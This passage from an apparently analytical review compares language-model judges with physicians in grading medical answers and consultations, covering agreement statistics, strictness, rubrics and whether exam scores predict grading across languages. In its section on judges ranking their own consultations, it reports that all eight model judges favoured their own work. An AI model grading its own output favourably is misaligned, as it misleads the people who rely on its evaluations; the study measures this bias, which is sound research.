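| Criterion | Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM-70B | Med42-8B | Most favourable grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 98% | 99% | 95% | 95.3% |
| Missing content | 79% | 89% | 81% | 85.9% |
| Extent of possible harm | 91% | 57% | 70% | 99.2% |
| Likelihood of harm | 93% | 57% | 74% | 100% |

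OpenBioLLM was better than Llama at detecting missing content but much worse at assessing harm. The annotators rated the likelihood of harm as low for every answer, while OpenBioLLM rated it higher for 43% of them. OpenBioLLM also matched the annotators less often on empathy, 30% of the time against 49% for Llama.

These figures need a lot of caution. A judge that called every answer harmless without reading it would have beaten all five models on both harm criteria. Agreement among the annotators was also low, with Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but able to handle several raters) ranging from 0.016 for grammar to 0.440 for empathy. Such lopsided grades lower alpha, but they also mean that the data contain hardly any harmful answers on which to test a judge.

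The published results may also contain an error. The figures for Llama 3 70B are identical on all eight criteria to those for Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade, even though the team had to convert Prometheus 2's scores from a different scale. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and if one column is a copy of the other, the comparison between Llama and OpenBioLLM may be worthless.

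To make up for the lack of bad answers, Diekmann and colleagues had ChatGPT write 35 answers that contained subtle medical errors. The judges did well on these. The only missed answer that the team shows wrongly said that people can catch Kyasanur Forest disease from unpasteurised milk. Several better-known infections do spread that way, so the claim sounds right to anyone with a general knowledge of the subject.

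DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, report stronger evidence that medical training doesn't help. They asked judges whether answers to patients left out anything important. One dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and clinicians had found omissions serious enough to count in 34% of them. The other has 1,281 questions and answers from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The team measured the judges by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

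On MedExpert, no model did much better than guessing. OpenBioLLM scored 0.49 to 0.52 depending on the rubric, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 Mini both scored 0.50 to 0.56. On HealthBench, OpenBioLLM scored 0.50 to 0.59, while Llama 3.3 reached 0.65 and GPT-5 Mini 0.66. The HealthBench result is less certain because GPT-4.1, not a physician, checked the answers against the physicians' criteria. Llama 3.3 is also newer than the Llama model behind OpenBioLLM, which may account for part of its lead. Still, there is no sign in either dataset that medical training helped.

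The MedExpert result is just as hard to reconcile with choosing judges by exam score. GPT-5 Mini correctly answered 90.1% of the Korean exam questions with images, but it could barely tell a complete answer from an incomplete one. It differed from Llama mainly in being far stricter. Their published precision and recall imply that, on a five-point rubric without examples, GPT-5 Mini flagged roughly 90% of the MedExpert answers as incomplete and Llama roughly 15%. Giving the judges example gradings made them flag more answers but hardly improved their ability to identify the incomplete ones.

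Even when the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge marked it incomplete for not listing warning signs and conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia. Both points are sensible, and a medical exam would be unlikely to show which a clinician would consider essential. DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to compare the reasons, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the examples.

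A French study looks more favourable to medical training. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 500 answers that five small models had given to French medical questions. The judges decided whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. A physician had accepted 150 of the 500. The medical model MedGemma-27B had the highest F1-score, 0.605, just ahead of the general model Qwen3-Next-80B at 0.600. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.526 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.451.

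F1 ignores the bad answers that a judge correctly fails, and it rewards lenient judges here. The published figures are detailed enough to work out each judge's kappa and its two error rates:

| Judge | Good answers passed | Bad answers failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 87% | 0.45 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72% | 72% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, trained to grade | 63% | 75% | 0.36 |
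| GPT-5.1 | 32% | 96% | 0.33 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, untrained | 98% | 25% | 0.15 |

Qwen has the highest kappa, and MedGemma is level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma accepted 99 of the 350 bad answers, while GPT-5.1 accepted 15 but rejected two-thirds of the good ones. A hospital worried about dangerous advice might well prefer GPT-5.1, despite its low F1. The study does not compare MedGemma-27B with Gemma 3 27B, the general model from which Google developed it, although that comparison would be the most useful.

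The exam scores are misleading here. GPT-5, the version before GPT-5.1, answered 98% of the text questions in the 2023 Korean doctors' exam correctly, so GPT-5.1 presumably knows a great deal of medicine. But GPT-5.1 had the lowest kappa of the four large judges because it was too strict about what counts as the same answer. However, only one physician set the standard, and a second checked just ten answers, agreeing on nine. GPT-5.1 might have agreed more closely with a different physician.

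Training a model to grade had a clearer effect than training it in medicine. Belmadani and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small general model, on 184 examples of graded answers. Its kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.36, mainly because it stopped passing nearly every answer. A team could probably produce a similar set with less than a day of a physician's work, since the researchers started with 100 graded answers and created the other 84 by swapping and rewording them.

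### Longer answers and disagreement among physicians

Real medical questions often have several acceptable answers, so physicians' agreement with one another matters more. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected 16,041 expert ratings of answers to patients' questions in English and Chinese. Some questions came with photographs of skin conditions or wounds. The judge models could consult reference answers by medical professionals. The table shows how well each judge's scores correlated with the experts', averaged across three correlation measures.

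| Judge | Skin, English | Wounds, English | General health, English | Skin, Chinese | Wounds, Chinese | General health, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The three large models, all since superseded, are so close that the best one changes from column to column, and a single exam score can't predict those changes. Prometheus 2, a small model trained for general grading, is much weaker in every column, so such training evidently doesn't fully make up for a model's small size. The English and Chinese columns can't be compared directly because the English experts rated overall quality, while the Chinese expert rated consistency with the reference answers.

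Correlations of about 0.4 look poor, but it is hard to know how poor, because Yim and colleagues don't report how well the two physicians who rated the English answers about skin and wounds agreed with each other. The closest figure to a measure of agreement comes from the wound questions, where the experts accepted 97.5% of the reference answers written by their colleagues. As a judge, GPT-4o gave those reference answers an average of only 0.55 out of 1 in English and gave its own answers 0.61. The experts preferred the reference answers and gave GPT-4o's answers 0.86. This looks like another case of self-preference, although the comparison isn't quite even, because the judge had three references for GPT-4o's answers and two for the physicians'.

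Yim and colleagues also tested the judges without the reference answers. On the skin questions, GPT-4o's correlation with the experts fell from 0.38 to 0.18 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 0.41 to 0.14, which put Gemini behind GPT-4o. On the wound questions, the correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.19, respectively. Both judges therefore depended heavily on the physicians' knowledge, and a team that tests a judge with reference answers can't assume that the result will hold without them.

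Agreement was much higher in a study of electronic consultations. At Stanford, family doctors and other generalists can send a written question to a specialist, who replies after reading the patient's record. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write replies to 40 of these questions. Three internists judged whether each reply was medically consistent with the specialist's, and so did several models. DeepSeek R1 had a kappa of 0.75 with the internists' majority vote, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.70.

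Wu and colleagues compare this with the internists' kappas of 0.69 to 0.90 against the majority. But each internist's vote counts toward that majority, so an internist is outvoted only if both colleagues disagree, an advantage the judges did not have. Compared in pairs, the internists had kappas of 0.57, 0.59 and 0.34, an average of 0.50. DeepSeek R1's kappas with the same three people were 0.65, 0.61 and 0.55, an average of 0.60. Relative to the internists, the judge therefore does better in this fairer comparison than in the published one. With only 40 cases, its kappa of 0.75 has a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.90, which is too wide to rank it against Gemini.

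The judges' task was also fairly narrow. They had the specialist's reply, and their instructions were to fail any reply that recommended a drug the specialist hadn't. In one example they were given, a specialist wanted new blood tests before changing a patient's thyroid medicine, while the model's reply recommended raising the dose immediately. A judge can spot that conflict without knowing which reply is right.

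Another automatic method split each reply into about 25 claims and counted how many the specialist's reply supported. It did worse, with a kappa of only 0.40, because it gave every claim equal weight. The internists explained that one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, usually decided a case.

The internists hardly agreed when they had to choose which reply they preferred. Among the replies that the majority considered consistent with the specialist's, one internist preferred the model's version 82% of the time and another 13% of the time, so no judge can agree well with both, regardless of its medical knowledge.

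### Leading models that grade differently

Models with very high exam scores can give very different grades. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini on five sets of clinical cases with the same rubrics that physicians used. On one set of teaching cases, Claude agreed with physicians on 82% of grades, while physicians agreed with one another on 77%. On a set of emergency cases, the figures were 91% and 88%. But on a set of well-known diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28 to 30% of the time, and Gemini 68%. No model matched the physicians on all five sets.

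The differences come partly from how strictly each judge scores, and a model's strictness can change with the task. GPT-5 was the most generous of the three judges on one set of published hospital cases, but it scored the well-known diagnostic cases 15 points lower than physicians did.

GPT-5 was also too strict in a larger test. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 HealthBench items that physicians had already graded. The physicians considered the criterion met in 77% of cases. The closest judge's rate was 3.8 percentage points lower, and GPT-5's was nearly 19 points lower. Some of the other judges were too lenient and passed almost everything.

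A much smaller model can be the better judge when it only has to compare an answer with a reference. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92.2% of 500 answers. GPT-5 rejected 27 answers that both Qwen3-4B and a larger Qwen model had accepted, and an expert agreed with the Qwen models on 23 of them. A model of the same name and size was the second-worst judge in MedQADE, where it had to apply a rubric instead of matching two answers.

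However, strong judges aren't always too strict. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether chatbots were suitably cautious when a question left out facts needed for a safe answer. On 50 responses graded by two clinicians, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

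## Judge models compared with clinicians on conversations

Most comparisons between judge models and physicians involve single answers. In the few that involve conversations, the judge's task varies widely. Some judges only have to find a stated fact in a reply, others decide whether a reply or a whole consultation meets a specific criterion, and others form an overall clinical judgment. How much a judge's exam score could matter depends largely on its task.

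### A repeated question and a missing one

Suppose a 52-year-old man tells a chatbot that his lower back has hurt since he moved a sofa two weeks ago. The chatbot asks where it hurts, whether the pain spreads down a leg and what makes it worse. In its sixth turn it asks how long he has had the pain, then recommends painkillers and gentle exercise. It never asks about numbness around the groin or difficulty urinating. Doctors call such symptoms red flags, meaning possible signs of something dangerous. Here they would suggest pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, which can require emergency surgery.

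A judge can spot a repeated question, like the one about a headache in the Korean study, just by reading carefully. To notice a missing question, it also needs medical knowledge. It has to know that a doctor should ask a patient with back pain about numbness and urination, which is the kind of fact that medical exams test. Without that knowledge, it would pass an interview that dangerously left those questions out. It also has to check every turn, because the patient may have volunteered that he has neither problem, and it would then be unfair to fail the chatbot for not asking.

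A rubric that listed the question would supply the medical knowledge, as with the measles vaccine, so the judge would only have to check whether the chatbot asked it. Without a rubric, the judge needs that knowledge and also has to decide how much to penalize an otherwise polite and thorough chatbot for not asking.

### Finding a stated fact

In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 write a conversation between a clinician and a patient around each of 32,155 recommendations from clinical guidelines. They cut each conversation off just before the clinician gave the recommendation and had a chatbot write the next reply. They gave the recommendation to the judge, GPT-4o, which marked whether the reply contained it. In a second task, the chatbot read the whole conversation and listed the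 recommendations it found, and GPT-4o checked whether the right one was on the list.

Clinicians and postgraduate medical students marked a sample of the same outputs. GPT-4o's kappa with them was 0.70 for the replies and 0.84 for the lists. These figures overstate the agreement because they leave out the cases where the human raters gave half a mark for a partial match, which made up about 44% of the replies and 41% of the lists. In a rough recalculation from the published percentages that includes the half marks, kappa for the replies falls to about 0.5 if half a mark counts as a failure, and to less than 0.3 if it counts as a pass.

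In one of the judge's doubtful verdicts, the guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for a cancer of the eye, and the chatbot said only that newer treatments such as immunotherapy might be an option. GPT-4o passed the reply because tebentafusp is a kind of immunotherapy. More medical knowledge would not have helped, because GPT-4o had the pharmacology right and the verdict depends on how specific a match has to be.

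The chatbots' own results also suggest that finding a recommendation in a conversation takes little medical knowledge. Llama 3 8B, a small and old model, listed the right recommendation 79.4% of the time, and GPT-5 79.5%. But when they had to come up with the recommendation themselves, Llama succeeded in only 21.8% of conversations and GPT-5 in 63.2%. Tan and colleagues did not penalise a chatbot for listing extra recommendations, so the scoring of the listing task was a little lenient. Still, a judge that only has to find a stated fact has a task much closer to listing recommendations than to coming up with them.

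### Applying a specific criterion

Many judge models grade conversations against a written criterion. In the Korean pre-consultation study, for example, the judge decided whether each question drew out new information. The largest test of such grading uses HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. A chatbot writes the next reply in a conversation, and the judge, originally GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met.

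OpenAI also collected physicians' marks, so other teams can test other judges against them. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), this set has 29,511 judgements about 3,671 conversations, with marks from two to five physicians for each. The physicians used HealthBench's 34 broad "consensus" criteria, not the thousands written for individual conversations.

The usual measure in these studies is the macro F1-score, the average of two F1-scores. One is for recognising criteria that a reply meets, and the other is for recognising those it doesn't meet. Suppose two raters both mark a share p of the criteria as met, and each of them passes a share b that the other fails. Then

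macro F1 = 1 − b / [2p(1 − p)]

κ = 1 − b / [p(1 − p)] = 2 × macro F1 − 1

Two raters seldom pass exactly the same share, so kappas converted this way are approximate.

In *MeditronFO*, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, but that is an easy standard to meet. The macro F1 scores were 0.698 and 0.672, and the kappas were about 0.40 and 0.34. On 52 conversations that *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reused, physicians agreed more with one another (0.728) than English-language judges agreed with them (0.667 to 0.674).

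DeLucia and colleagues give a much higher figure, 0.79, for GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench judge, which is hard to believe. If physicians' disagreements were random errors around a shared view, a judge that matched that view perfectly would correlate with any one physician at √0.34, or about 0.59, which converts to a macro F1 of about 0.79. GPT-4.1 would have to be almost perfect to reach this, so the figure is more likely to be a mistake or to come from a different calculation.

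A single agreement figure can hide a difference between how well a judge does on criteria that are met and on those that are not. *MAM-AI*, the study of an assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, reports five judges' results separately for HealthBench criteria that physicians had marked as met and those they had marked as not met. The kappas are newly calculated from those figures, for the items on which the physicians agreed.

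| Judge | Met criteria passed | Unmet criteria failed | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 253B | 92.9% | 55.3% | 87.4% | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.3% | 44.6% | 88.7% | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 67.9% | 81.6% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.7% | 69.5% | 79.1% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 71.8% | 0.32 |
| Passing everything | 100% | 0% | 85.2% | 0 |

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement, but it marked more than half of the unmet criteria as met. GPT-5 had the lowest agreement and kappa, although it was the best at identifying unmet criteria. If met and unmet criteria count equally, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b tied for the highest average, at 76%, and Maverick had the lowest, at 70%. The judges differed much more in strictness than in how well they told good replies from bad ones. The team chose gpt-oss-120b, partly because its overall pass rate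 was closest to the physicians' and partly because they could run it themselves.

Strong judges can also disagree with one another when they share a rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted errors into answers by OpenAI's o3 to HealthBench questions. Three leading models from different developers then graded both versions. Each judge's marks could favour the original, favour the altered answer or leave them tied, and all three judges agreed on the result for only 37.7% of the pairs. The test is demanding because marking one criterion differently is usually enough to break a tie, but safety checks are meant to detect errors like those inserted here.

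HealthBench judges grade one reply at the end of a conversation, while *MedDialogRubrics* has judges grade a whole consultation of up to twelve turns. Most importantly, its criteria include "must-ask" questions like the one about numbness. A model drafted them from medical guidelines, and three experts voted on whether to keep each one. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 judged the consultations, and the team compared their verdicts with those of experts on 300 cases. The judges' majority verdicts had an F1-score of 75 to 79% against the experts' verdicts, which would be a kappa of roughly 0.50 to 0.58.

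The team also tried stricter and looser ways of combining the three judges' verdicts. Requiring all three to agree generally lowered agreement with the experts, while giving credit when any one judge did worked best for GPT-5's consultations. This suggests that the judges more often missed a question the chatbot had asked than credited it with one it hadn't. Missing a question is a reading error, which a medical exam would not reveal. *MedDialogRubrics* reports agreement only for the three judges combined, so it can't show whether the judge with the most medical knowledge agreed best with the experts.

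Agreement can be higher with a judge built for a particular rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026) tested one on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical replies. The judge's macro F1 was 0.844 (kappa about 0.69) against one group of physicians and 0.808 (kappa about 0.62) against another. The groups had 90 and 45 members. One consisted mostly of residents and the other of fully qualified doctors, so part of a judge's apparent accuracy depends on whose opinion counts as correct.

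### Forming an overall judgment

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge that gave an overall score with one that worked through a list of small criteria. The cases come from English and Chinese medical forums, where a patient or doctor describes a case and a verified physician replies. The chatbots write an answer to each case rather than holding a dialogue. A small model, Qwen3-4B, turned each physician's reply into criteria, such as whether the answer identifies the likely cause. GPT-4.1 then marked every criterion as met or not met.

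Two physicians checked 50 cases with 292 criteria. The scores from the criteria had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for the overall scores. The second correlation has a p-value of 0.07, which means that if overall scores were unrelated to the physicians' scores, a sample of 50 cases would still produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 7% of the time.

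With so few cases, both correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.50 for the overall score and from 0.31 to 0.71 for the criteria. The comparison also favours the criteria, because the physicians used them to grade the answers. A judge that uses the same criteria should match the physicians better than one without them, even if its clinical judgment is no better.

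Yan and colleagues have some evidence that overall scoring missed real faults. The overall scores clustered near the top of the scale, and the judge gave credit to some answers that had missed a contraindication (a reason not to give a patient a particular treatment). The judge may have lacked information about the contraindication or given it too little weight. A criterion would help in both cases.

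Even with the criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians much less than they agreed with each other. On single criteria, its macro F1 was 0.76 and the physicians' was 0.89. These convert to kappas of about 0.52 and 0.78.

A broad rubric can also produce much better agreement than Yan and colleagues found. In *Beyond the Individual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Aegle, a system that interviews a simulated patient and then writes a note for the patient's record. GPT-4o-mini judged the notes for clinical reasoning, adherence to the standard format and readability. Licensed physicians used the same rubrics to score 150 notes from each of two sets of Chinese hospital cases. Correlations between the judge's and physicians' scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 on one set and from 0.63 to 0.84 on the other.

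Correlations were highest for clinical reasoning and lowest for readability. One would expect the reverse if the judge's main weakness were a lack of medical knowledge. The reasoning rubric describes in detail what earns each mark, which probably raised the correlation for reasoning.

The notes came from three models of quite different quality, which makes high correlations easier to achieve. In the main results for the first set, about 45% of the variation in the judge's reasoning scores was between the three models. If the physicians' scores varied in the same way, and the judge and the physicians agreed perfectly on the models' averages, the correlation of 0.86 would imply a correlation of about 0.75 among notes by the same model, which would still be good agreement.

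But the physicians graded only the notes. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, also scored the interviews for skills such as the order of the questions, and Chen and colleagues did not compare those scores with physicians'. On the first set of cases, all nineteen systems averaged between 3.88 and 4.04 out of 5 for how they arranged the conversation, although the average length of their interviews ranged from fewer than 5 turns to about 30. GPT-4o-mini probably gave nearly every interview a 4, though it is possible that the systems were all equally well organised. A team that relied on the correlations for notes would have no warning of this problem with the interview scores.

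### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also reach the same overall verdict as a clinician for different reasons. When a judge and a clinician in the study by DeLucia and colleagues both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only about a quarter of cases, partly in 45.2%, and not at all in 30.2%.

This can happen because "incomplete" doesn't specify what is missing. Most answers omit several things, and a judge can call an answer incomplete because of any one of them. In the HealthBench part of the study, 77% of the answers counted as incomplete. A judge that called a random 77% of them incomplete would give the right verdict 65% of the time.

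Across all the judges and rubrics in the study, the judge and the clinician gave the same verdict in 55% of 27,135 comparisons. The published figures imply that both the verdict and the reasons fully matched in only about 19% of all comparisons. These shares are rough, but a few errors in matching the reasons could not explain so large a gap.

The mismatch matters most when a team uses the judge's explanations to improve a chatbot. In the case of the pregnant woman who asked about lifting weights, the developers would add a list of warning signs but still leave out the advice about weights that could fall on her abdomen, and the judge's score might rise anyway.

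When a judge objected to an answer that the clinician had accepted, the objection concerned something optional in 50 to 81% of cases, depending on the rubric. Judges that accepted an answer the clinician had rejected usually gave no sign of detecting the clinician's concern.

Example gradings and instructions to look for omissions helped the judges find more gaps, but not weigh them as a clinician would. With the simplest rubric, the share of wrongly accepted answers in which the judge had missed the concern completely fell from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the share in which it identified the omission but rated it unimportant rose by 27.3 percentage points. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

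Each of these answers was a reply to a single question. In a long consultation, a judge and a clinician could object to many more things, so agreement between their verdicts may be even weaker evidence that they had the same reasons.

### Judges that rank their own consultations

Ansari and colleagues tested overall judgment on real dialogues, in the sense that a model playing the doctor talked with a simulated patient over several turns. Eight models each conducted the same 200 consultations, for a total of 1,600, and each model then ranked all eight versions of every consultation without knowing which model had produced them. For each consultation, the team calculated

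self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

If the other judges rank a consultation fourth on average and the model that produced it ranks it third, the result is +1. Every judge ranks the same text, so a model doesn't appear biased merely because its consultations are good. The next table shows the results for full-length consultations. It also gives the difference between the score (from 0 to 5) that a model gave itself and the other judges' average, and the share of rival consultations that it ranked below its own.

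| Judge | Self-preference in ranking (places) | Difference in score | Rivals ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.20 | +0.21 | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.90 | +0.08 | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.80 | +0.63 | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.65 | +0.25 | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.47 | −0.14 | 88.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.41 | +0.28 | 29.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.37 | −0.10 | 82.5% |
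| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.11 | +0.14 | 27.5% |

All eight judges favoured their own consultations in the ranking, by an average of 0.61 places, although the result for Qwen 3.8 27B could be chance. This preference did not clearly change with the length of the conversation. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own work above 88% of its rivals, but the other judges also ranked it highly, so its self-preference was moderate. It gave itself lower scores than the other judges did, so a team that looked only at scores would think it was biased against itself.

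Text length mattered even more than authorship. In the full-length consultations, doubling the length of a model's text was associated with a rank about 2.7 places better, out of a possible seven. Longer consultations may have been more thorough, or the judges may have rewarded wordiness.

The study shows that the judges disagree in a predictable direction, but not which of them comes closest to a physician's judgment. Only clinicians could settle that, and their review was not complete when Ansari and colleagues published. GPT-5.6 Sol might be right about its own consultations and the other seven judges wrong, though it would be odd if all eight models were right about their own.

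There is some evidence that gaps in medical knowledge don't cause self-preference. If judges favoured their own answers because they didn't know enough medicine to see the errors, the bias should be worse in the specialties they know least about. In a companion test with 620 questions from practising doctors, the bias ranged from +0.32 to +2.94 places across judges but varied by only about 0.6 places across medical specialties, no more than chance would produce.

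In the same test, removing the rubric left the bias about the same, and telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%.

### Exam scores and agreement with clinicians

Nobody appears to have published a study that correlates judges' exam scores with their agreement with clinicians on conversations. Combining exam scores and agreement results from separate papers reveals little, because most judges took different exams, graded different material and were evaluated with different statistics.

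GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are one of the few pairs of models with comparable figures for both exam performance and agreement with clinicians. On the Korean exam questions with images, GPT-5 scored 93.9% and GPT-5 mini 90.1%. On the HealthBench criteria in *MAM-AI*, GPT-5 agreed less with physicians than GPT-5 mini did, with a kappa of 0.32 against 0.38. But when met and unmet criteria count equally, GPT-5 did slightly better, averaging 76% against 75%. Whether the model with the higher exam score is the better judge therefore depends on the measure, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

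GPT-4o-mini averaged 70.3% on KorMedMCQA, below the human examinees, yet its scores for clinical reasoning in the intake notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.84 and 0.86. A team that required a high exam score would have rejected it. The agreement results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini can't be compared directly, because GPT-5's is a kappa for single criteria and GPT-4o-mini's are correlations for whole notes.

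High exam scores are also a poor guide to how well a model answers patients' questions itself. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested models on 238 real exchanges from a forum where patients ask doctors follow-up questions. They cite a MedQA score of 90% for GPT-5, but GPT-4o, which compared each reply with the physician's, rated only 41.2% of GPT-5's replies to the forum questions fully correct. They did not check GPT-4o's ratings against physicians' ratings, so the 41.2% depends on a judge of unknown reliability.

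The missing study would be fairly cheap, because the physicians' marks for HealthBench already exist. A team could have a range of models take the same medical exam and then grade the same HealthBench replies. If the true correlation between exam scores and agreement with the physicians is 0.7 across weak and strong models, testing about 14 models would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Among the leading models, the narrower range of scores might reduce the correlation to 0.24. The same chance of detecting it would then require more than 130 models, far more than the number of leading models available.

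Such a study would still cover only single replies and broad criteria. Researchers would need physicians' marks for whole consultations, with separate results for each judge, to learn whether exam scores predict which judges notice the unasked question about numbness. They should also have the judges grade each consultation twice, once with the must-ask questions in the prompt and once without. If medical knowledge matters, judges with high exam scores should have a clear advantage without the list and a much smaller one with it.

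## Whether the relation holds when the language changes

Most published exam scores come from English-language exams, so a team that needs a judge for Korean or Swahili consultations may have few other scores to use. An English score helps only if models that do well on an English exam also do well on a local one, and if models that answer questions well in the local language also grade well in it. Researchers have compared exam scores across languages for dozens of models, but they have rarely compared exam scores with grading performance in languages other than English.

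### From an American exam to a Korean one

Kweon and colleagues tested whether the US benchmark MedQA could substitute for the Korean exam KorMedMCQA. The rank correlation between the two was 0.763, well below MedQA's correlations with other English benchmarks, such as 0.928 with MMLU-Pro and 0.909 with BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The team also calculated Kendall's tau, which was 0.586 for MedQA and KorMedMCQA. This means that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both exams about 79% of the time, compared with 90% for MedQA and MMLU-Pro.

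Kweon and colleagues conclude that MedQA, the US exam, is not a reliable proxy for the Korean exams, but their scores suggest that this is mainly a problem with small models. Of the 29 models in their main results with both scores, the same 15 rank in the top 15 on both exams. The rank correlation, calculated here from those scores, is 0.86 among these 15 models and only 0.17 among the other 14. For example, Yi-1.5-34B came 16th on MedQA and 25th on the Korean exams, while EXAONE 3.0, a small model trained on Korean and English, came 27th on MedQA and 16th on the Korean exams. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. At that time, a team choosing among large models would have lost little by using the US exam, but a hospital limited to small models needed the Korean one.

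Extra training in Korean seems to raise a model's score on Korean medical exams more than extra medical training in English does. EEVE, a version of the general model SOLAR trained further in Korean but not in medicine, scored 54.9% on KorMedMCQA, against SOLAR's 48.9%. On MedQA it scored a point lower than SOLAR. Meerkat 70B, which was trained further on English medical text, gained 2.0 points on MedQA over the Llama model it came from and lost 0.1 on the Korean exams. Meditron3 70B, another medical model, gained 0.2 on MedQA and lost 0.8 on the Korean exams, and the smaller Meditron3 8B lost more than a point on both. Most of these changes are small enough to be chance, but none is evidence that English medical training helps with a Korean exam.

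Some of the Korean scores also appear to reflect the answer format. Gemma 2 2B got 13.3% of the doctors' questions right, although blind guessing among five options would give 20%. Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.4% on the pharmacists' exam but only 27.3% on the nurses' exam, where most models scored highest. The scoring script probably could not find a valid answer in many of these two models' outputs. That would help explain why KorMedMCQA scores correlate as closely with scores on a test of following instructions as with scores on a medical exam.

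Korean law accounted for about a third of the errors that professionals reviewed, but it is harder to tell how much it matters for choosing a judge. A judge needs to know the law if a chatbot advises clinics on their legal duties, but not to notice that a chatbot has repeated a question. Local treatment guidelines matter more often. Kweon and colleagues mention acute pyelonephritis, a kidney infection for which the US and Korean guidelines differ. A judge that knew only the US guideline could mark advice that is correct in Korea as wrong. A score on just the clinical questions from the doctors' exam would therefore be more useful for choosing a judge than the overall average.

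### Languages with little text to learn from

Models' exam scores fall much further below their English level in languages with little digital text to learn from. In *HealMed*, the HealMed Research Team (2026) gave 14 models the same medical questions in nine languages, after two medical experts had checked and corrected each translation. Most were multiple-choice exam questions, and the rest asked whether one medical statement followed from another. The table shows how far average accuracy fell below the English level.

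| Language | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

An English score can't predict which models will lose the most accuracy in other languages. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B had nearly the same average accuracy across the nine languages, 65.0% and 65.3%. But in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, Qwen scored 26.8 points lower than in the other six languages, while Gemma scored only 9.7 points lower. Medical training did not prevent the drop, since the three medical models scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower.

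The middle half of the models spanned 8.5 points on the exam in English and 44.4 points in Zulu, about five times as much. This wider spread should strengthen the correlation between exam scores and grading, the reverse of range restriction. If the correlation among these models were only 0.3 in English, the formula for range restriction would give about 0.85 in Zulu. That estimate is optimistic, because models probably also differ more in other ways in Zulu, such as how fluently they read it. Still, an exam in a poorly resourced language can rule out many models that look fine in English.

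Exam scores are much less help in choosing among the leading models. The five strongest, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Correcting the machine translations moved the models' average scores on the Zulu datasets up or down by an average of 5.8 points. A team that relied on an uncorrected translation of an exam could therefore easily rank these five models wrongly.

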